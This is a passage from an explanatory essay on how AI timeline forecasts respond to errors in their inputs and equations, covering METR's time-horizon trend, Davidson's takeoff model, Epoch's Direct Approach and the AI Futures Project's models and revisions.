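Farmer and Lafond then made more than 6,000 forecasts as if from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the theory predicts, once they allowed shocks in one year to carry over into the next. However, the forecasts always started from a known current cost and had no counterpart to an unknown training requirement. The study therefore supports the claim that rate errors grow with distance, but it doesn't measure the size of level errors in AI forecasts.

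### A measured trend

The same algebra works for anything that grows exponentially. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the time horizons of AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, or roughly 0.53 OOM a year. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about 2 OOMs longer, and reaching it would take 3.7 years at that pace.

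METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the same research, states that if all the measured horizons are wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival date changes by only about 2 years. The formula gives a similar result, 1 divided by 0.53, or 1.9 years. METR presents this as a sign that its forecasts are robust, but for a milestone just under four years away, a 2-year error is about half the remaining time.

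METR reports that fitting the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone brings month-long tasks, a near milestone, about 2.5 years closer. That is a larger shift than a tenfold level error causes, but it doesn't come from the rate alone, because refitting a line changes its height as well as its slope. If only the doubling time changes, from 207 days to the 143 that Kwa and colleagues got from 2024 models, the 2 OOMs take about 1.1 years less, which is a smaller shift than the level error causes.

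The data also constrain the rate better than the level. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's horizon, because a task set that is too easy raises the estimates for all the models together. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

### Why the late dates stretch out

An uncertain gap spreads the forecast evenly. If *g* is 0.6 and *G* could be 9, 12 or 15, the milestone is 15, 20 or 25 years away. An uncertain growth rate doesn't behave like this, because it is in the denominator. With *G* at 12:

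| Growth, OOMs a year | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 13.3 |

Growth that is 0.3 too low adds 20 years to the wait, while growth that is 0.3 too high removes less than 7. If the low, central and high rates are equally likely, the median wait is still 20 years, but the average is 24.4. A wider range of rates increases the difference. If *g* is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 1.1, the earliest possible date is 11 years away, and there is a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 60.

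Climate scientists have argued about such a tail. In a simple model that Roe and Baker analysed in 2007, the warming from a given disturbance is a reference amount divided by 1 − *f*, where *f* measures how strongly the climate amplifies its own changes. Symmetric uncertainty about *f* produces a long tail of very high temperatures. *Climate Stability and Policy* (2008) quotes their view that this shape is "inevitable" when the feedbacks are substantially positive. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) disputes this, finding that the effect disappears in models where the feedback's strength changes with temperature.

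An AI forecast doesn't have to have a long tail either. The 40-year date requires growth to stay at 0.3 OOM a year for 40 years, and the tail also depends on how the forecaster describes her uncertainty. If she puts a symmetric range on years per OOM, the inverse of *g*, the forecast date is *G* multiplied by that number, and the long tail disappears.

Strong evidence about the rate can also remove most of the tail. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% probability that AI will reach month-long tasks within a window about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They say their data make a doubling time much longer than 8 months unlikely, so the growth rate never gets close to zero in their calculation. The window does not account for future changes in the trend, which they consider a bigger source of uncertainty than everything it includes.

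### Why COCOMO-II behaves differently

COCOMO-II estimates an amount of work instead of a date. With average ratings, a tenfold overestimate of size makes that estimate 12.6 times too high, while a tenfold error in the training requirement adds 1.7 years to the invented forecast. Timeline models are therefore less sensitive to huge level errors than COCOMO-II is, for a reason unrelated to the explanations Mathew and colleagues gave for their result.

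COCOMO-II also has no growth rate to divide by. The closest equivalent is its exponent on program size, because an error in the exponent matters more for larger programs. Raising the exponent by 0.1 multiplies the estimate by 1.6 for a program of 100,000 lines and by 2 for a million lines. An exponent that is 0.1 too low divides the estimate by the same factors, so COCOMO-II has no equivalent of the runaway late dates.

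Turning the work into a schedule does require a division. Mathew and colleagues give the example of a project that needs 100 months of effort, which five developers would finish in 20 months. With the equivalent of only two and a half developers, the project takes 40 months, and with seven and a half it takes 13.3. These figures match the AI example because dividing work by staff has the same form as dividing a gap by growth. However, their experiment tested level errors in a model without this division, so it gives no reason to worry less about errors in a growth rate.

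### When growth isn't constant

*T* = *G*/*g* assumes that growth continues at the same rate until the milestone arrives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that compute, algorithms and data could technically keep growing at current rates until about 2030, but experts disagree about what happens after that. If the growth rate changes, the milestone arrives when the yearly gains add up to *G*.

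Suppose growth in the invented example stays at 0.6 OOM a year for 5 years and then halves. The near milestone still arrives in year 5, just before the slowdown. The distant one needs another 9 OOMs at 0.3 a year, so it arrives in year 35 instead of year 20. Level errors also move the forecast date further, because developers cover any extra distance at the slower rate. A requirement a thousand times higher now delays the distant milestone by 10 years, twice as much as before.

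Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how a realistic slowdown in compute growth would change the forecast date. They used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, which AI systems reach later, the delay was 7 years.

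In their model, algorithmic progress also slows when compute grows more slowly, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. The simple sum leaves this effect out. For the distant milestone, halving compute growth alone from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers *g* to 0.4 and moves the date from 20 years away to 30. If algorithmic growth halves as well, *g* falls to 0.3 and the date moves to 40. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only constraint on research, which excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed it up by themselves.

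*GATE* makes growth depend on research spending and lets it slow as hardware and software approach their physical limits. Unlike the sum, it also distinguishes better algorithms, which make every existing chip more useful, from better hardware, which helps only the chips companies buy afterward.

Feedback can instead make the date earlier. If AI systems speed up AI research, effective compute grows faster as it increases, so dividing the gap by today's growth rate gives a date that is too late. Genewein and colleagues note that such a loop could in theory produce infinite growth in a finite time, but that frictions in real systems usually bend the curve into an S shape well before then. Nobody knows when those frictions would begin to slow AI research.

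## What simulations of AI timeline models show

Most AI timeline models are more complicated than a gap divided by a growth rate. They include feedback, so changing one input also changes how fast other quantities grow, and the only practical way to find the effect on the forecast date is to rerun the model. Several groups have done this, but they varied different inputs in different ways, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of inputs.

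### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch wrote the code and ran the simulations. "Takeoff" here is the time between AI that can do 20% of the cognitive work people were paid for in 2022 and AI that can do all of it. Davidson calls the latter artificial general intelligence (AGI). In outline, the model works like this:

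1. Spending, chips and algorithms improve roughly in line with past trends, so the effective compute of the largest training run grows.
2. The size of that run determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that all the tasks need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the easiest 20% need 10³².
3. When AI can do 6% of the tasks, investors notice its potential, and spending grows faster.
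4. AI also does part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up step 1.

With Davidson's best guesses, AGI arrives around 2040.

In Davidson's model, a level error can cause a longer delay than in the simple formula. If every task needs ten times more compute, AI reaches the 6% mark later, so spending grows at its slower rate for longer.

Epoch's Monte Carlo analysis drew 10,000 sets of inputs from ranges that reflect Davidson's beliefs. AGI arrived by 2029 in 10% of the runs and by 2043 in 50%, and in another 10% it had not arrived by 2100. The median is therefore 14 years later than the 10th percentile but at least 57 years earlier than the 90th. An uncertain growth rate produces this kind of long late tail. The feedback probably lengthens it, because runs with a high requirement take longest to reach the faster growth in steps 3 and 4.

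These percentiles combine the effects of all the inputs. To examine the training requirement separately, Epoch reran the analysis with a range that favours lower requirements and left the other ranges unchanged. This compares two opinions about the requirement, but doesn't measure how much of the original spread the requirement caused. Epoch also published an analysis of each parameter's importance, but describes it as "superficial".

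The two most important inputs are the training requirement, which Davidson took mostly from Cotra's brain-based estimates, and the "effective FLOP gap", which is how many times more compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest 20%. His best guess for the gap is 10,000. Widening the gap while holding the requirement for AGI fixed makes AGI arrive earlier, because the easier tasks then need less compute. AI automates those tasks sooner, so the extra money and research help also arrive sooner.

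If we instead hold the requirement for the easiest 20% of tasks fixed, a wider gap means that the hardest tasks need more compute, which pushes AGI later. So even the direction of the effect depends on what the analyst holds constant, and so does any ranking of inputs by importance.

Changes in the biological estimates move the date of a brain-based forecast more when growth is slower. At a steady 0.6 OOM a year, moving the date by 20 years would take a change of 12 OOMs in the requirement, so critics exaggerate when they say that modest changes can shift it by decades. But if growth falls to 0.1 OOM a year before the milestone arrives, because spending can't rise any further, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the milestone by a decade. The criticism may therefore hold for the late half of Davidson's distribution but not the early half.

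### The Direct Approach and GATE

Epoch's Direct Approach, also from 2023, bases the requirement on written text instead of brains. Epoch considers a hypothetical judge who reads scientific writing by either a human or a language model. The better the model, the more she must read to be 90% sure which wrote it. If she would have to read more than a typical scientific paper, Epoch treats the model as good enough to do science. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method and reports what happened when the group changed some of the inputs in Epoch's interactive version.

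Convergence Analysis concentrated on two inputs that nobody has measured. One is the length of text with which the AI has to fool a human judge. The other is the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text the judge needs than a perfect statistical reasoner would. A slower judge is easier to fool, so a higher slowdown factor lowers the training requirement. Epoch AI based its range for the slowdown factor on an internal poll, with a median of 53, and calls the factor "perhaps the most subjective" input.

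Convergence Analysis made the changes in the table one at a time. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The second column is a rough calculation based on the middle of each range and the scaling law that Epoch used, a formula for how language models improve with training.

| Change | Effect on the training requirement | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None (slowdown factor of 6.6 to 433) | None | 2033 |
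| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2.5 OOMs higher | 2039 |
| Text ten times as long | 6.5 OOMs higher | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 8 OOMs higher | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis remarks that its adjustments didn't span many orders of magnitude and yet produced completely different forecasts. But a small change in these inputs is an enormous change in compute. The text that a perfect reasoner needs is inversely proportional to the AI's avoidable error, the part of its error in predicting text that better training could remove. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, with training compute *C* divided in the best way between a larger system and more data:

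avoidable error ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α + β))

DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes the exponent about −0.154. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 3 million, times as much compute. A tenfold mistake about the judge thus puts the estimated training requirement off by a factor of about 3 million.

This is why the Direct Approach looks so much more sensitive than the simple formula. Measured in compute, the errors are very large, and the date moves by a few years for each factor of ten. The number of years isn't constant, however. The smallest change in the table costs about 2.4 years per OOM and the largest about 5.4. Epoch limits how much of the world's output can go into one training run and how far algorithms can improve, so growth slows and the later factors of ten take longer. (The ranges for the slowdown factor also became narrower, which affects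 the median as well, so these figures are only approximate.)

Favourable changes had much less effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. Epoch excludes requirements that past training runs have already met, so more favourable assumptions about the judge can't move the date much earlier than the present.

Convergence Analysis also tested the scaling law. Epoch researchers had tried to reproduce DeepMind's result and concluded that the published formula didn't fit the data. When Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected numbers into another, downloadable version of the model, the median requirement fell from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The chance of arrival by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%.

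With DeepMind's numbers, the program's median was 2054 and the interactive version's was 2033. This 21-year gap is twice the effect of correcting the scaling law. Convergence Analysis suspects that the program and the interactive version use different values for the two inputs about the judge. None of these runs changed the growth rates, though, so they don't show whether algorithmic progress matters more than the judge.

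Epoch's later GATE model returns to the approach of the Full Takeoff Model. With every input at its median, it reaches AGI in 2034, but a single run can't show how sensitive that date is to any of the inputs. As in the Full Takeoff Model, a level error can also affect growth, because a higher requirement delays automation and so reduces how much AI helps with research in the meantime.

### A tenfold error in measured time horizons

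METR's time-horizon trend is a much simpler case because it has only a level and a rate. METR estimates that a tenfold error in the level would shift the forecast by about 2 years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, and the estimate assumes that each doubling takes around 7 months.

The doubling time has shortened since then. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR then revised its set of tasks, and the new version showed a faster trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland estimates it at 4.5 months.

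A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which adds 13 months to the forecast at 4 months per doubling. A shorter doubling time reduces this delay and the wait for the milestone by the same proportion. If a milestone is 6 doublings away, the error adds 55% to the wait, whether a doubling takes 4 months or 7.

The actual error may also be larger than the tenfold error tested. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is 5 doublings, or 20 months at the current pace.

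An error in the horizon's starting level alone would add 20 months to the forecast, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026. Suppose a milestone is 6 doublings away on the extrapolated trend, or 24 months at 4 months per doubling. If the starting horizon is really 33 times shorter, the milestone is about 11 doublings away and the wait is 44 months. If the starting horizon is right but doubles every 8 months, the wait is 48 months. If both the starting horizon and the doubling time are wrong, the wait is 88 months.

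On its own, the error in the number of doublings adds 20 months, and the error in the doubling time adds 24. Together they add 64 months, because each extra doubling also takes twice as long. A test that changes one input at a time misses the 20 months that come from combining the errors. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence about a long-run rate, but if AI does improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, the tenfold case greatly understates how wrong a forecast based on the trend could be.

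### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around the same trend, but added the effect of AI on AI research. Its main steps are:

1. Plot measured time horizons against effective compute instead of against the date. Extend the line to the horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and read off the effective compute required.
2. Use that requirement to set the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute.
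3. Combine the coding done by humans and AI with the compute available for experiments, and multiply by "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The result is the amount of research done.
4. Let research improve the software. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
5. Multiply software efficiency by training compute to get the new effective compute, and return to step 2.

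The forecasters ran a Monte Carlo analysis with correlations between a few inputs. They describe their published sensitivity analysis as basic. The five inputs they found most influential became the main sliders on the model's website.

The AC date is very sensitive to three inputs: how long the horizon currently takes to double, how much easier or harder each further doubling gets, and how long a horizon AC requires. Research taste matters more after AC arrives, and the time from AC to superintelligence depends heavily on how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute.

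Moving the model's doubling-time slider up to 9.5 months puts AC in December 2039. Making each further doubling take almost as long as the one before puts it in January 2040. Raising only the required horizon, even to its slider's maximum, delays AC less than either of these changes. Within the limits of the sliders, the inputs that control growth can therefore move the date further in this model than the required horizon can.

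The required horizon is extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo's original median was 3 years, while the other early estimate was roughly 130 years. They differ by a factor of about 43, or 5.4 doublings. If each doubling took 5.5 months, using the higher estimate would make the forecast about two and a half years later. The difference is smaller in the model's central case because later doublings take less time.

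An error in the growth rate can have a larger effect. With a plain exponential trend and Kokotajlo's other December inputs, AC arrived in 2034. Shortening the doubling time from his earlier estimate of 5.5 months to about 4 months brought AC forward to 2030. This reduction of about a quarter removed roughly half of the wait, while in a simple extrapolation it would have removed only a quarter. The difference may arise because a faster trend reaches AC before much of the slowdown in compute growth that the forecasters assume.

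In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required horizon from 3 years to 1. In a simple extrapolation, the shorter doubling time takes about 13 months off a four-year wait, while the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months. The actual model is more complicated, and the forecasters had also added new data. However, Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, even though only Kokotajlo is listed as having lowered the requirement. Both comparisons suggest that the doubling time mattered more than the required horizon.

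In METR's simplified version of the model, a different pair of inputs is important. One is β, which determines how quickly software improvements get harder to find, so a high β reduces growth. Once software is ten times as efficient, keeping it improving at the same percentage rate takes about three times as much research if β is 0.5, and ten times as much if β is 1.

The other parameter, 1/*v*, determines how slowly AI takes over research tasks as effective compute increases. If the share of automated tasks follows an S-shaped logistic curve, going from half the tasks to 99% of them takes 99 times as much effective compute when *v* is 1, but about 9,800 times as much when *v* is 0.5. Halving *v* therefore increases the gap in effective compute from 2 orders of magnitude to 4, much as a higher training requirement would.

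METR found that high values of β and 1/*v* delayed the median date for 99% automation the most, and that the other parameters had modest effects. The other parameters also varied in each test, so the result doesn't depend on one set of best guesses. β affects growth and 1/*v* affects distance, so the result doesn't support a simple rule that rates matter and levels don't. According to METR, the main uncertainties behind the forecast are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks.

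### How far the forecasters' own choices matter

Three people can put different inputs into the AI Futures Model and get similar early dates but very different late ones. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives these forecasts for AC, after each forecaster had adjusted the model's output:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
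| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, and the 90% dates are 40 years apart. Anyone testing whether a wrong input matters would get a different answer depending on whose ranges they used and whether they looked at the median or the late tail. (By then the forecasters were also using revenue and the speed-up of coding to estimate the requirement.)

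The forecasters don't fully trust their own ranges. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Such a bias would make the simulations understate how much disagreement about the inputs is reasonable.

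Varying the inputs can't reveal a mistake in the equations either. Davidson's code calculates the compute needed to automate any share of tasks from two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the effective FLOP gap. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP, a thousand times more than his estimate of 10³⁶, while the easiest 20% still need 10³². To enter this, a user has to raise the gap between the two from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The formula then spreads out the requirements for the easy tasks as well, and the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5.

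Making the hardest tasks harder therefore causes investors in the model to notice AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. A Monte Carlo analysis would include this effect in every run without showing that anything was wrong. To find the problem, someone has to read the code or notice that the output makes no sense.

In November 2026 the forecasters got new evidence about one output of the AI Futures Model, the speed-up in progress due to AI. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three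 sets.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the runs that matched the new estimate. They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The median arrival date in the matching runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth between May and November was then less steep than in most of the runs they had kept.

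A single observation therefore moved the forecast by more than a year, even though the equations and original ranges stayed the same. Knowing that the output was too low isn't enough to identify the faulty input, because several combinations of inputs can produce the same speed-up. Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the model, but reached no strong conclusions about why it had been wrong.

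The estimate used to filter the runs is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If it were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that more compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI are the wrong ones to keep, and the filtered dates are too early.

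## Errors that come from the form of the model

Forecasters have to choose a model's equations as well as its inputs, and changing the inputs leaves the equations the same. In the software experiment, all of a project's ratings together mattered about as much as its size, although no single rating mattered nearly as much. The equations of a timeline model might likewise matter more than any one input. They are also harder to check, because a simulation normally uses the same equations in every run.

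Most of the evidence on these errors comes from the AI Futures Project, which publishes its code, pays outsiders who find mistakes in it, and has explained in some detail why its forecasts changed.

### A trend that speeds up

In April 2025 the group released *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research and then surpasses people at every mental task, all during 2027. The group also released an accompanying model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder (AC), which only has to replace a company's programmers. A superhuman coder has to get as much done as 30 copies of each programmer, all working 30 times faster than normal.

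The model extended METR's trend in time horizons, but not always with the same curve. In 45% of the runs the horizon grew exponentially, so every doubling took equally long. In another 45% it grew superexponentially, which just means faster than exponentially. Many curves fit that description, and the forecasters picked one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. (In the other 10%, growth was slower than exponential.)

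Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The second then takes 5.4 months, the third about 4.9, and *n* doublings take

6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months

As *n* increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 60 months, ten times the length of the first doubling, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

| Doublings needed | Months, exponential trend | Months, accelerating trend |
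|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 39 |
| 20 | 120 | 53 |
| 30 | 180 | 57 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 60 |

Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand, so a thousandfold error in the starting horizon moves the forecast down one row. On the exponential trend, this delays the forecast by 60 months, however far away the milestone was. On the accelerating trend, the delay is 14 months if the milestone was 10 doublings away and 5 months if it was 20 away, because every ten extra doublings take up about 65% of the time left before the five-year limit.

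Errors in the speed-up don't shrink like this. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, 20 doublings take 77 months instead of 53. For a milestone that far away, an error of five percentage points in the speed-up shifts the forecast about five times as much as being wrong by a factor of a thousand about where AI is today.

Yet the original model used one fixed value for this percentage in every accelerating run, so the simulations could not show how much the results depended on it. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the forecasters set the factor to 0.9 because it "seems roughly reasonable".

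### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. One objection was that, on the accelerating curve, the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Even if an AI started with a horizon of one nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still reach that horizon before the end of 2029.

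A Reddit user tried a version of this in the actual code, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion or about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, so the runs behind that date hardly responded to the change. The median moved to 2035, presumably because of the runs without built-in acceleration. At the model's initial 4.5 months per doubling, 36 more doublings add 13 years to an exponential trend, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

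An AI system with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds can't do anything useful, and nobody who learned that AI was at that level would still expect it to outperform a software company's whole staff about a year later. If a forecast stays the same after such a change in its input, its stability is a fault, because the change should have moved the date. METR presented the small effect of a tenfold error in its horizons as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable for a plain exponential trend. But a curve that would reach the milestone from almost any starting horizon can produce the same kind of result. To distinguish the two cases, a forecaster has to ask how far the date should have moved.

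titotal also drew several curves that arguably fit METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. The table gives the dates on which four of them reach the horizons that the model's two main forecasters required for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, with AI also speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
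| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at about 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two required horizons differ by a factor of 80. This difference changes the forecast by about half a year on the accelerating curve and four years on METR's trend, so how much the input matters depends on the form of the model.

In the table, the form of the model doesn't always matter most. For the shorter horizon, the two exponential curves give dates about four years apart because their doubling times differ. Switching from the faster of them to the accelerating curve moves the date by only one more year. The form makes the biggest difference when growth stops, and the data can't rule that out. METR had measured only 11 systems at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, with three parameters each, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached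 infinity and the other a horizon of a few months.

### The forecasters' reply

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters accept that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. But they think lowering the starting horizon alone is a mistake. In their view, doublings get easier because the AI gets more capable, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also take longer to double it. They would move the whole curve to the right so that it still passes through 15 minutes with the original doubling time.

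This reverses the result. In the example with a 6-month doubling, if AI starts ten doublings further back, its first doubling takes 17 months, and it needs 112 months to reach the original starting point. The same thousandfold change causes a delay of 14 months or less in the table, and 60 months on an exponential trend.

Which calculation is right depends on the kind of error. If AI were a thousand times less capable than it is, the forecasters' version makes sense. But if METR's tasks were too easy and overstated every horizon by the same factor, the measured doubling time would still be correct. A forecaster would then correct only the starting horizon, and the accelerating curve would barely move. Perturbation tests usually imitate this second kind of error, so the reply doesn't remove the problem unless the forecaster also decides that the acceleration will begin later.

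The forecasters have reasons to expect some acceleration. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by that measure, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. So if finite effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the trend has to speed up at some point. They also argue that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes a little more skill at planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes.

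titotal wasn't persuaded, partly because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. An amateur with good tutorials can perhaps do a week-long job, whereas a year-long one tends to need somebody with years of experience.

The argument from infinite horizons seems a fairly strong reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't help determine when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the forecast date depends on both. Lifland guessed how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what his guesses implied for the model, and found that the chosen curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He feels that substantial acceleration begins at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple, but changed the median factor from 0.9 to 0.92. With a 6-month first doubling,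 that small change moves the infinite horizon from 60 months away to 75.

### A wrong formula between two accepted numbers

titotal's critique also led to the discovery of an error that involved no wrong input. The model needed to know how much AI speeds up research at each point between the present and the superhuman coder. The forecasters estimated a factor of 1.1 for the present and 8.5 for the superhuman coder, and let the code fill in the values between. Halfway along, the code took the geometric mean of the two factors:

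√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this only for the part of the speed-up above 1, since a factor of 1 means no speed-up at all:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Correcting the code delayed the median date by nine months, even though both versions start at 1.1 and end at 8.5.

titotal noticed that something was wrong with the model by running it backwards. For 2022 it gave a speed-up factor of about 0.6, which would mean that researchers were much slower with AI than without it. Varying the 1.1 and the 8.5 would not have exposed the error. Running a model into the past takes little work and can catch mistakes that varying the inputs can't.

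This is not a very strong test, though. The forecasters point out that METR's data are few and noisy and combine three sets of tasks. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fitted the past much better and the exponential curve fitted it worse. The forecasters admit that the accelerating curve's good fit was largely luck.

After the forecasters addressed the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of their own, Lifland's median for the arrival of the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

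Wrong inputs can distort a forecast at least as much as errors in the model's form. According to the reply, some key parameters in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model seem to have been far off, and correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. That shift is larger than the combined effect of all the corrections to the *AI 2027* model.

### Five years from a new model

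In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model. With every parameter set to Lifland's median, the old model's accelerating version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The group published a rough breakdown of the difference.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before the milestone | About 2 years |
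| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as people | About 1 year |

The largest item is mainly a correction to the equations. In the old model, if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency grew twice as fast from then on. This ignores that improvements get harder to find. On AXRP, Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold but would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to the best possible. In the new model, AI also has less effect on research in the years before the milestone. Half of that reduction comes from fixing the interpolation bug, and the rest from a more cautious method.

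Omitting compute for experiments was also an error in the model's form. The old model included only labour as an input to software progress, so a simulated company with very fast AI programmers never had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations and two from changes to the numbers. No single number can have contributed much more than a year, since each of those two items covers several. In this case the form of the model mattered more than any one input, at least by the group's own accounting. The exact split deserves little weight, because the changes interact and each one's share can depend on the order in which they are made. The total delay also depends on the starting point, and is only a little over three years when measured from the old model's exponential version, which gave September 2028.

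Some errors in a model's equations can also be described as errors in its inputs. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which amounts to setting β in METR's simplified model to zero in every run. A missing term works like an input with one fixed value, so it accounts for none of the variance, however wrong that value is.

The Monte Carlo medians can also differ a good deal from the dates a model gives with every parameter at its median, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains. The same article reports that in April 2025 Lifland's overall judgement was a median of 2031 for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. He moved it to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections to the old model, and to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new one.

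New inputs later moved his forecasts back toward earlier dates. His median for AC went from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

In December, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a purely exponential one and left his other inputs unchanged, which moved his AC forecast five years later, to 2034. He then shortened the doubling time, which moved the forecast four years earlier, to 2030. In his version of the model, the choice of curve therefore matters roughly as much as an error of about a quarter in one growth rate.

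He wasn't sure he should have left the other inputs unchanged. A new equation can change what an input means as well as its effect. For example, someone who believes in an exponential trend probably has a different idea of what a long horizon means, and might not require the same horizon for AC.

The December model at least makes the shape of the curve adjustable. A single parameter sets whether doublings get easier, get harder or stay equally hard, so a simulation can vary it like any other input. But the model can only produce curves from that one family, which excludes a trend that rises quickly for two years and then levels off completely.

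### Three methods that agreed

One way to guard against a bad equation is to forecast the same thing by several methods and see if they agree. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* did this for AC, using three methods to set the effective compute that AC requires.

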